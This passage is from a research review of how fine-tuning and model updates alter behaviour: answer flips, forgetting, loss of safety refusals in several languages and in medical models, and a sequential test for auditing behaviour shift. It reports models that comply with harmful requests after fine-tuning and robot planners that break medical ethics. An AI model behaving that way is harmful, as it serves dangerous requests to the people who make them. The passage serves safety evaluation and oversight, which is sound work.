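A new signal may predict flips only because it contains the same information as the model's confidence, so Sheng and Lu used an added-value test. On the items that the original model had answered correctly, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns scores into a probability, to predict flips from the modified model's confidence. They then added a second signal and checked whether predictions improved on items left out of the fitting. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen item that did not flip. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

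### Which signals worked

Confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro and 0.65 to 0.74 on GPQA. Other signals rarely improved on it. Lucky guesses may partly explain this, since they tend to have low confidence and are the answers most likely to change.

The symmetrical divergence between the two models' option probabilities had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro, far higher than the other measures. But once the tester knows that the original answer was right, any change of answer is a flip, so the measure only detects that the answer changed. Sheng and Lu sensibly left it out of their main comparison.

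The results for longer answers varied more. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the five updates, with drift and divergence computed on the modified model's answer.

| Benchmark | AUC of confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift | Change from adding KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 | −0.071 to +0.038 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 | −0.007 to +0.086 |
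| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 | −0.079 to +0.232 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 | −0.020 to +0.112 |

On GSM8K, confidence was usually enough. On MATH, likelihood drift and KL divergence gave clear improvements in three of five updates. They helped most often on code, perhaps because a program can look fluent and still contain one fatal error. The best signal also varied by update. On MATH, representation drift averaged over the answer raised the AUC by 0.135 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where likelihood drift and KL divergence added nothing.

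The code results are weak evidence. HumanEval has only 10 to 17 flips per update, and the test divides them into five groups, so each check uses only two to four flips. The largest gain on HumanEval, for Gemma, is measured from a confidence AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance (0.50), so random guessing would also have shown a gain of 0.08.

Combining all the signals that compare the two models seldom helped. In 20 of the 30 cases, the combination's AUC was within 0.01 of the best single signal's. On HumanEval, it ranged from 0.066 higher to 0.198 lower, as one would expect from fitting a formula with several inputs to a dozen flips.

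Flips are not limited to questions that were hard for the original model either. Low confidence in the original model predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.64. Sheng and Lu also looked at a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the new model was so much stronger. In that update, the relationship reversed on MMLU-Pro, with an AUC of 0.30, so the flips were concentrated among Llama 2's more confident answers.

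A tester with answers from both models could simply check whether they agree, but the study doesn't include this check among its signals for mathematics. Measuring likelihood drift on the modified model's answer takes less compute, because the original model only has to score that answer, not write its own. It is still untested whether drift finds flips as well as checking for disagreement does.

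### The dispute over KL divergence and forgetting

KL divergence, measured only on prompts from the new task, might also show how much a fine-tuned model has forgotten overall. This second use matters more to someone without the original training data.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose an empirical law that a model forgets more the further fine-tuning moves its outputs from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence.

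Their strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints for each training method, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change for 52% to 55%.

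Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which digit labels would solve the task with the smallest possible KL divergence. A network trained on those labels by ordinary supervised learning forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that, at least in a network this small, the divergence itself affects forgetting and isn't just a side effect of the training method. In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the weaker fit to measurement noise.

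Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting and less divergence than supervised training. But across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and lost accuracy was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation. Among the supervised runs, a larger divergence did not reliably mean more forgetting. For example, training Llama-3.2-1B on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions gave a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks. Training it on a larger model's answers gave a higher divergence, 48.4, but a smaller loss, 28.9 points.

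Both groups measure the divergence in the same direction and on the new task, so the definition doesn't explain their disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one language model many times with different settings, while Chen and colleagues pooled different models and tasks, with few runs of each, and estimated each divergence from 100 examples. Chen and colleagues' tasks also produce divergences on very different scales. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one supervised run on general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points elsewhere, while reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points. Pooling such runs will lower the correlation even if KL ranks the runs correctly within each task.

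A later test was inconclusive. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and task. The evidence supports using KL divergence to compare fine-tunes of the same model on the same task, but not setting a fixed threshold below which a fine-tune is safe.

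Measuring the divergence on text that resembles the original training data, which a language model can generate itself, would be more direct. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, and that penalising KL divergence on the replayed text works better than ordinary training on it.

Sheng and Lu asked which individual answers a model will lose, and none of this settles that question. The closest earlier work is Jin and Ren's *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), which measures how much each of many fine-tuning runs worsens a model's performance on each of many training examples, and uses the patterns to predict further losses. This method requires the training examples and repeated fine-tuning, so an outside tester can't use it on a finished release.

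### Sending risky requests back to the old model

Flips are harder to find in real use, where nobody knows in advance whether the original model would have answered correctly. When Sheng and Lu ranked all the MMLU-Pro questions, including those the original got wrong, the AUC of confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong. The AUC of likelihood drift sometimes fell less, as with the Llama update on MBPP, where it went from 0.74 to 0.72.

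They then tested a fallback that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model and the rest to the new one. Choosing that 10% at random would repair about 10% of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using confidence | Flips repaired using drift or KL | Net change in accuracy using drift or KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
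| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Repairing flips did not raise accuracy in the first two cases, because the fallback also loses answers that only the new model gets right. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 lost 45 of Qwen2's correct answers but gained roughly 166 others. A request that looks risky is therefore more likely to be one where the new model is better, unless the signal distinguishes losses from gains. The only clear success was on HumanEval, where the fallback repaired 5 of Gemma's 17 flips for a net gain of 1.8 points, or only about three programming problems.

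The operator has to keep both the old and new models in memory, which Echterhoff and colleagues describe as often infeasible for large models. The signal that worked for Gemma also requires the old model to write a full answer to every request before the system can decide which model to use, so the operator has to run both models on all traffic. Sheng and Lu chose each signal after seeing the results, whereas an operator would first have to choose a signal and set its threshold using labelled examples from its own users' requests.

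## Safety losses after harmless fine-tuning in a multilingual model and in medical models

A tester can check mathematics answers against an answer key, but has to judge whether a model's answer to a harmful instruction is itself harmful, and that judgement can be wrong. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used GPT-4 as the judge and showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits, and counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five scores. Fine-tuning for a single pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset,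 raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1% respectively.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the safety loss. More passes through the data did not always increase it, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

### What later studies confirmed and qualified

Harmless fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with a language model's help, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each version. Including repeats and alternative settings, they tested 357 models on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the English version raised Gemma-3-1B's compliance with these requests from 30.2% to 65.5%, but lowered Qwen3-0.6B's from 83.2% to 69.8%. Qwen's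 drop is probably not an improvement, since the model also followed fewer harmless instructions.

The results depended as much on the language of the test as on the model. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance with harmful requests in English generally fell after fine-tuning in other languages, so testing only in English could have made the model look safer. Scores on a general-knowledge test did not consistently rise or fall with compliance.

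The result also depends on when training stops. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful prompts after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then declined. By the last pass, which usually gave the best accuracy on the new task, only Llama-3.2-1B showed an average increase in harmful answers. Qi and colleagues trained for a single pass, so they may have tested their models when harmful answers were near their peak. Hawkins and colleagues also saw the largest changes after one pass.

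Some of the apparent harm in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' data came from the *guard*, an automatic classifier that labels a model's answers as safe or unsafe. Two of their datasets train a model to reply with a single letter or word. Qwen models fine-tuned on these began to answer harmful requests the same way, and the guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Safety scores are unstable even without this problem. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly large differences after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

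Researchers have several explanations for the loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises work suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the weights, which would make it easy to disturb. Other work attributes the loss to particular features of the fine-tuning data. Testers cannot use any of these explanations to predict whether a given model will become more or less safe.

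### A harmless fine-tune tested in four languages

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, asked how much of the change that a guard reports is real. Their test case was a business adapting a small open model for a support assistant in English, Korean and Chinese. They used Tiny Aya Global, which has 3.35 billion weights, and trained an adapter on 600 harmless instructions with answers, each in all three languages (1,800 rows in total). The training made three passes over the data, and they repeated it with three random seeds.

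The researchers gave the model 291 harmful requests from a public set called MultiJail before and after fine-tuning, in the three training languages and in Swahili. Another model, Qwen3Guard, labelled each answer. The researchers counted an answer as flagged if the label was "unsafe" or "controversial", and recorded separately whether the answer was a refusal. They also ran Qwen3Guard on answers to 250 harmless prompts worded to look unsafe (249 in Swahili).

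The researchers preregistered three main predictions before evaluating the second and third runs: the Korean flagged rate would rise more than the English one, a repair method would keep the Korean rate below that of ordinary fine-tuning, and refusals would fall in Swahili. All three held in every run, although the researchers had already seen the first run's results when they made the predictions. They treat almost everything else in the paper as exploratory and did not correct for the large number of checks.

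| Language | Flagged answers to harmful requests, original | Change after fine-tuning | Change in flagged answers to harmless prompts | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | +3.7 | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | +5.5 | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | +7.5 | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | +2.5 | −9.3 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the three runs. In Korean, the flagged rate reached 17.9%, with individual runs between 15.5% and 19.2%. The English change could easily be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to +3.8.

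Refusals fell in all four languages, including English, where the flagged rate barely moved. A model can stop refusing and still give an answer that the guard passes. In Swahili, the guard may also have missed harmful answers. The researchers took the Swahili answers that the guard had passed, machine-translated them into English and ran the guard again. The flagged rate was then 17.9% for the original model and between 25% and 29% for the three modified models. Running the guard a second time can only add flags, and nobody checked the translations. Even so, the near-zero Swahili change in the table is weak evidence that harmful answers did not increase.

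The limit on answer length could have distorted the comparison. In the first run, 34% of the original model's Korean answers hit the limit of 256 tokens, against 8% of the modified model's, so the guard often received only the beginning of the original's answers. Generating the cut-off answers again with a limit of 1,024 tokens changed the Korean rise only from 12.7 to 13.2 points.

### The same rise without Korean training rows

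Poor Korean training data seemed a likely cause, since 7 of 30 Korean rows failed a spot check. So Nikkumbh and colleagues removed Korean from the training set and replaced most of the removed rows with more English and Chinese. The Korean flagged rate still rose to between 18.2% and 18.6% in the three runs.

Training on 600 rows in a single language also raised the flagged rate, by 8.0 points with English, 11.2 with Korean and 11.6 with Chinese. A business that fine-tuned and tested only in English would have missed this. The rise was not limited to Korean. Among six other languages not used in training, the flagged rate rose by 11.7 points in Thai, 9.4 in Javanese and 8.1 in Vietnamese.

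Korean may not be especially vulnerable. On a second set of 200 harmful prompts, the flagged rate rose by 10.5 points in Korean and 11.8 in Chinese. The experiments don't explain why the rate changed more in some languages than in others. In the languages with larger changes, the original model may be weaker, the guard may be more sensitive, or the style of the answers may have changed more.

### How much of the rise came from the guard

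It is tempting to assume that a guard's errors cancel when the same guard scores both models. Suppose it flags a share *s* of harmful answers and a share *f* of harmless ones. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate *h*, the flagged rate is

*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*).

If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by (*s* − *f*). That factor is at most 1, so the guard can understate the change but not overstate it. If a guard overstates a change, its error rates must differ between the original and modified models.

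To check whether this had happened, four people read Korean answers from the first run without being told which model had written them. One was an author of the paper. The other three, called A, B and C here, were native Korean speakers from outside the team.

| Reader | Prompts | Marked unsafe, original → modified | Guard flagged on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author, first sheet | 94 | 1 → 5 | 2 → 11 |
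| Author, second sheet | 145 | 5 → 11 | 6 → 18 |
| Outside reader A | 225 | 11 → 28 | 13 → 54 |
| Outside reader B | 150 | 26 → 52 | 12 → 53 |
| Outside reader C | 150 | 12 → 39 | 12 → 53 |

The outside readers' sheets included all 53 prompts on which the guard's verdict had changed, so their raw counts exaggerate the rise. After weighting to represent all 291 prompts, the rise was 6.0 points for reader A, 10.4 for B and 9.6 for C, compared with 14.1 for the guard. All three readers confirmed that the modified model had become less safe in Korean, but the rise they found was roughly 40% to 75% of the guard's.

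The author's readings showed no statistically significant rise (p = 0.22 and p = 0.070). This seems to be due more to having too few prompts than to disagreement between readers. The author's counts rose by about 4 points on both sheets, close to reader A's 6.0, and the author and reader A gave the same mark to 370 of the 378 answers both had read. The outside readings are better evidence because the author knew which result the team expected and could often guess the model from the length of the answer.

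Judged against the author's marks, the guard's error rates differed between the two models. Across both sheets, the guard flagged 4 of the 245 answers from the original model that the author considered safe (1.6%), and 15 of the 224 from the modified model (6.7%). Of the answers the author considered unsafe, it flagged 5 of 11 from the original model and 17 of 20 from the modified model. Both differences make the measured rise in unsafe answers larger than the real one.

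The answers to harmless prompts give a rough estimate of the same error without a human reader. The guard flagged 5.5 points more of the modified model's Korean answers to these prompts. If the new style of answer caused the whole increase, the real rise on harmful requests would be 7.2 points instead of 12.7, which is in line with the human readings. This correction may be too large, because a model that refuses less also gives more answers for the guard to flag. In Chinese, the increase was larger on harmless prompts than on harmful ones (7.5 against 4.4 points), so the same subtraction would leave no rise. Nobody has compared the Chinese answers before and after fine-tuning by hand.

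Using a different guard model would not have solved the problem. The team labelled 30 answers in each language and required a judge to match at least 24 of the labels. Qwen3Guard matched exactly 24 in Korean. Three alternatives, including an OpenAI model that was given the labellers' rule as its instructions, matched between 18 and 22.

Human readers disagreed too when the team repeated the experiment on a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1 3B. The guard's flagged rate in Korean rose from 19.2% to 40.3%, again with no detected change in English, but its flagged rate on harmless Korean prompts also rose, from 4.0% to 17.1%. On 150 prompts, the author marked 83 of the original model's answers and 84 of the modified model's as unsafe. Reader A marked 9 and 14 on 75 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers B and C each detected a rise on about 50 prompts, from 9 to 20 and from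 7 to 15. On the 100 answers that all four read, the author marked 57 as unsafe and the others each marked between 20 and 29, so the author seems to have applied a much stricter standard. The paper calls the rise on Granite likely but not established, which seems fair.

Human reading takes little time compared with the rest of such a project. Reader A marked 640 rows in at most 101 minutes. Scoring harmless prompts with the same guard needs no Korean speaker.

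### Whether the model was simply damaged

Fine-tuning Tiny Aya to follow instructions made it worse at that task, and its score fell from 6.32 to 5.89 on a 7-point scale. The loss of refusals could therefore have been part of a general decline.

As one control, Nikkumbh and colleagues changed the weights at random, matching the size of the real update in each part of the network. Two such versions changed the Korean flagged rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, compared with +14.1 for the real update in the same run. Kaya similarly found that, in quantisation, the pattern of the rounding errors mattered more than their size. The random changes also left the instruction score intact, so they rule out the size of the update as an explanation but not general damage to the model.

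Applying only a quarter of the fine-tune's update came closer to separating the two. The Korean rate rose by 4.0 points, with no detected fall in the instruction score. But after subtracting the guard's change on harmless prompts, the remaining 3.2-point rise could have been due to chance.

Better evidence comes from a fine-tune that succeeded at its own task. The researchers trained Tiny Aya to summarise news articles in one sentence, with 400 examples in each of the three languages. Its score for overlap with human summaries rose by 8.2 points, from 31.2, partly because it wrote shorter answers. The Korean flagged rate still rose by 4.5 points. The guard's flags on harmless Korean prompts did not change, so its reaction to a new style is a poor explanation for the rise. A loss of general ability is harder to rule out, because the model's score for following other instructions fell by 0.45,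 about as much as in the main experiment.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Both repairs in the study use the original model's refusals, so they need none of the developer's safety data. The team gave the original model harmful requests that were not in the test and saved 47 refusals. The simpler repair adds one or five copies of each refusal to the training data. The other, SafeGrad, compares each training step with the step that would strengthen the saved refusals, and removes the part that conflicts.

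The table shows the two runs the researchers used to compare the repairs. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

| Training | Korean answers flagged | English over-refusal | Korean over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5%, 18.9% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 5.6%, 5.6% |
| SafeGrad | 8.2%, 9.6% | 8.8%, 10.8% | 7.2%, 7.2% |
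| Refusals mixed in once | 8.6%, 8.2% | 14.4%, 15.2% | 9.6%, 9.2% |
| Refusals mixed in five times | 6.2%, 6.2% | 15.2%, 14.8% | 11.2%, 10.0% |

Five copies brought the Korean rate almost back to the original model's, but the model then refused about 15% of harmless English prompts instead of 9.6%. SafeGrad reversed less of the rise but kept over-refusal close to the original level. On Granite, however, SafeGrad raised English over-refusal from 9.6% to between 21.6% and 25.2%.

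The comparison relies entirely on the guard, since nobody read the repaired models' answers. Mixing in refusals teaches a model to refuse explicitly, and the guard may be more likely to pass such answers. The saved refusals also respond to requests from the same collection as the test, which probably makes both methods look more effective than they are. On the second set of harmful prompts, both methods still kept the Korean rate lower than ordinary fine-tuning did.

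Qi and colleagues also mixed in safety examples in 2023, with a weaker result. Adding 500 to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original model's 5.5%. Adding 1,000 did no better.

Someone who receives a finished model can use neither method without repeating the fine-tune. The SafeGrad code came from a library called SafeTune. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe the library in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* and sort repairs by what the user must supply. Methods that constrain training require the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor could instead adjust the model's activations while it runs, or patch the finished weights if they have reference versions of the model from before and after safety training.

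### A medical fine-tune under stress

A safe medical model must refuse harmful requests and also respond soundly when a patient's account is confusing. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) studied seven models in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. One of their comparisons was between Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions and doctor–patient conversations. They wrote 240 cases, 40 for each of six tests, and gave the models a clean version and a harder version of each case.

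In one test, the model must identify the most urgent problem. The clean version lists sudden chest pain, a scraped knee and hair loss. In the harder version, the patient talks mostly about going bald and mentions the chest pain in passing. In another test, patients contradict the evidence, for example by denying that they drink when their blood results point to alcohol damage. A fairness test changes details that should not affect the assessment, such as the patient's sex, age or place of residence.

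The study's flip rate is the share of questions a model gets right in the clean version but wrong in the harder one. A negative flip instead compares two models.

| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | Medical fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent problem, right in clean version | 38 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Of those, wrong in harder version | 8 (21%) | 10 (29%) |
| Contradictory patient, right in clean version | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
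| Of those, wrong in harder version | 9 (27%) | 14 (50%) |
| Fairness, pairs with different results | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning damaged stability and fairness, and that ordinary accuracy did not reveal the damage. They base the second conclusion on the clean urgency test, where the differences among all seven models were not significant (p = 0.12). The fine-tuned model did get four or five fewer of the 40 clean cases right in each test, which was a weak sign of damage but easy to dismiss.

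The evidence for the damage is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports p = 0.0005 for the fine-tune's flips on contradictory cases, but its supplementary table describes that test as a comparison with a different model, DeepSeek. The fine-tune also got 6 contradictory cases right after missing the clean version, and McNemar's test on 14 losses and 6 gains gives p ≈ 0.12. Across all 40 contradictory cases, the original model was right on 26 and the fine-tune on 20, a smaller gap than the flip rates imply.

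For fairness, the paper also compares the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro (p = 0.027) rather than with the original model. Comparing it with the original, 13 of 40 pairs versus 6 of 40, gives p ≈ 0.11 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. All of these comparisons point in the same direction, so a real loss is plausible, but 40 cases per test are too few to establish its size.

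The remaining tests measured how well a model extracts medical facts from a confusing account. The fine-tune scored lower on two, with 0.64 against 1.17 when the account contained irrelevant detail and 0.55 against 0.63 when events were out of order. It scored higher on emotional accounts, 0.27 against 0.05, although the paper reports that the fine-tune did worse on every safety measure. The scores are hard to interpret because the paper reports values near 5, but its published formula cannot exceed 1 for any answer of nine tokens or more. The formula multiplies two shares and divides the result by the logarithm of the answer's length.

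A low flip rate can mislead. In the same study, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B changed only 2 of 38 correct answers on the contradictory cases, while GPT-5 changed 9 of 33. But Qwen3-32B extracted far less information from noisy accounts than GPT-5 did, and Shen and colleagues argue that it was stable because it barely registered the added material. The study did not test Qwen3-32B at full precision, so its results don't show whether quantisation caused this.

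Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the answers. Two clinicians checked a sample of about 20% and agreed well with its scores. All the cases came from clinicians at one institution, and the study tested only one medical fine-tune.

### Medical models in control of a robot

A larger set of medical fine-tunes gave mixed results. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 models as the planner for a robot in a simulated hospital room, including 14 medical models paired with general-purpose counterparts. Each model could use 11 robot skills, such as moving to a location or picking up an object. Each received 270 harmful instructions in nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. A response counted as a violation if GPT-5.4 judged that it broke at least one of the American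 Medical Association's ethical principles.

Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' rates were 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.451). But the test is for a shift shared across the pairs, and large changes in opposite directions can average to near zero. The UltraMedical models, built on Llama, had consistently lower violation rates than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher rates. MedGemma's rate was higher than its counterpart's at 4 billion weights and lower at 27 billion.

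A developer therefore can't infer the effect of one medical fine-tune from another. A fine-tune can also only remove refusals that the original model made. Models in the Llama family, on which most of the medical models were built, violated the principles in 80.7% of cases on average, so many of them had few refusals to lose. The study has no human comparison like the one for Korean. The two researchers spot-checked 45 responses, too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 treated medical and general models alike.

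Nakao and Takemoto also wrote a harmless version of every instruction, to catch models that looked safe only because they refused everything. For the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, they tried adding to the prompt a reminder to behave responsibly, which lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, the 4-billion-weight MedGemma refused 96.3% of the harmless instructions, up from 7.0%, but still committed violations on more than 70% of the harmful ones.

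## A statistical test that watches for shifts in behaviour

The comparisons described so far use a fixed number of prompts and give one result at the end. This works for a single fine-tune, but less well for a regulator, who may want to keep checking that a provider's interface still serves the model the regulator certified, sending a few prompts at a time and stopping once the answer is clear. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance to get a low p-value even if the model hasn't changed. A tester who checks after each batch and stops at the first significant result will therefore raise too many false alarms.

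Checking results repeatedly as samples arrive can greatly increase the error rate. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a way to certify that an update changed little outside a range declared in advance. In its simulations, recomputing a standard 95% bound after every 5 samples wrongly certified 33% of updates whose unintended changes were exactly at the allowed limit.

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) present a test for a task they call *behavioural shift auditing*. An auditor can check the result as often as they like. The test requires only answers from the original and modified models and a function that scores one behaviour, so an auditor can run it through a provider's interface.

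### The null hypothesis and its tolerance

The scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the score is toxicity according to Perspective API, a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. Over many prompts, the original model's scores form a distribution *P* and the modified model's scores a distribution *P*′. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is

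*H*₀: *D*(*P*, *P*′) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures the distance between the distributions and ε is a tolerance that the tester chooses.

With a tolerance of zero, the test checks for any difference at all, which may be what a regulator wants. It is much less useful after a deliberate modification, because almost any fine-tune changes the scores a little, and a test with enough prompts will eventually detect the change. The tester already knows the model has changed and wants to know whether this behaviour has changed by more than an acceptable amount.

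Comparing average scores would miss some changes. A model that is always mildly rude can have the same average toxicity as one that is usually polite and occasionally vile. Richter and colleagues therefore use a small neural network, φ, which turns each score into a number between −*q* and *q*, with *q* below 1/2. The distance is the largest average gap that any network of this kind can produce:

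*D*(*P*, *P*′) = sup E[φ(*s*) − φ(*s*′)],

where *s* and *s*′ are the scores of the original and modified models' answers, E is the average over prompts, and "sup" means the upper limit over all such networks. If the distributions are identical, every network gives a gap of zero. If they differ, a good network gives high values to scores that the original produces more often and low values to the others.

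### Testing by betting

The method extends a zero-tolerance test that Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023) published in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and repeatedly bets that the two models differ:

1. The tester sends a new batch of prompts to both models and scores the answers.
2. A network φ, trained only on earlier batches, determines the result of the bet. The wealth is multiplied by *S*ₜ = ∏ᵢ [1 + φ(*s*ᵢ) − φ(*s*′ᵢ)] / e^ε, a product over the prompts in the batch.
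3. If the new wealth, *W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × *S*ₜ, has reached 1/α, the test reports a change and stops. Here α is the false-alarm rate that the tester accepts.
4. Otherwise, the tester retrains the network on all the scores so far, choosing the φ that maximises the sum of log[1 + φ(*s*) − φ(*s*′)], and goes on to the next batch.

Suppose φ gives 0.05 to every answer from the original and −0.05 to every answer from the modified model, and no network can do better. With zero tolerance, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.1. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. The wealth is 19.2 after 31 prompts and 21.1 after 32, so the test detects a change at the 32nd. A tolerance of 0.05 lowers the factor to about 1.046, so the test takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1 the factor is about 0.995, so the wealth shrinks and the test never detects a change.

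The tester can stop at any time because the bets are never favourable when the null hypothesis is true. In that case the average of φ(*s*) − φ(*s*′) is at most ε, so the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. This holds however the gambler uses past results, as long as each bet is fixed before the new scores arrive. Now imagine 1,000 gamblers who each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Their expected total wealth never rises above 1,000, so on average no more than 50 of them can ever reach 20. That is 5%, however long they play. The general result is Ville's inequality:

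P(*W*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any time *t*) ≤ α.

The guarantee covers one comparison. Ten independent tests on ten harmless updates, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Testing ten behaviours at once raises the same problem, for which Richter and colleagues suggest the usual correction of dividing α by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold rises from 20 to 200, but the zero-tolerance example needs only 56 prompts to reach it, up from 32.

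The opposite guarantee, that the test will eventually detect any shift larger than the tolerance, is weaker. It requires a network that learns well enough, and even a perfect network can miss a shift only slightly larger than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.098, the example's shift of 0.1 is too large, but each prompt multiplies the wealth by about 0.997, so the wealth shrinks. The paper's appendix treats any distance above the tolerance as enough to make the wealth grow, which is true in general only when the tolerance is zero.

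### Detection and false alarms on toxicity

Richter and colleagues first ran the test with zero tolerance on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They removed each model's safety training by fine-tuning the model on 50,000 instructions with unsafe answers, and saved ten versions along the way. The original and modified models then continued texts from the public dataset RealToxicityPrompts in batches of 100.

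For Llama, the test used up to 2,000 prompts per run and detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions further from the original. The abstract's claim that the test works with hundreds of prompts is fair for the larger shifts, but the test missed the smallest ones in about a fifth of runs, even after 2,000 prompts.

To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each of the three original models with itself, using different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. When the researchers also compared each of the ten modified Llamas with itself, one set off the alarm in two of its 24 runs (8%) and the other nine never did. Twenty-four runs are too few to check a 5% rate for a single model, but two alarms in 240 runs agree well with the theory.

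Richter and colleagues also tried the ordinary approach of repeating a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. It gave two false alarms in 24 runs on Llama, two on Gemma and none on Mistral. The betting test gave one on Llama and none on the other two models. These counts are too small to show much, and the 33% in the simulations above is better evidence that repeated checking causes false alarms.

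Adding random noise to the toxicity scores slowed detection, but the detection rates eventually reached the same level as without it. Scoring errors that differ between the two models, as the guard's did in Korean, are a bigger problem, because that difference would appear in the test as a change in behaviour.

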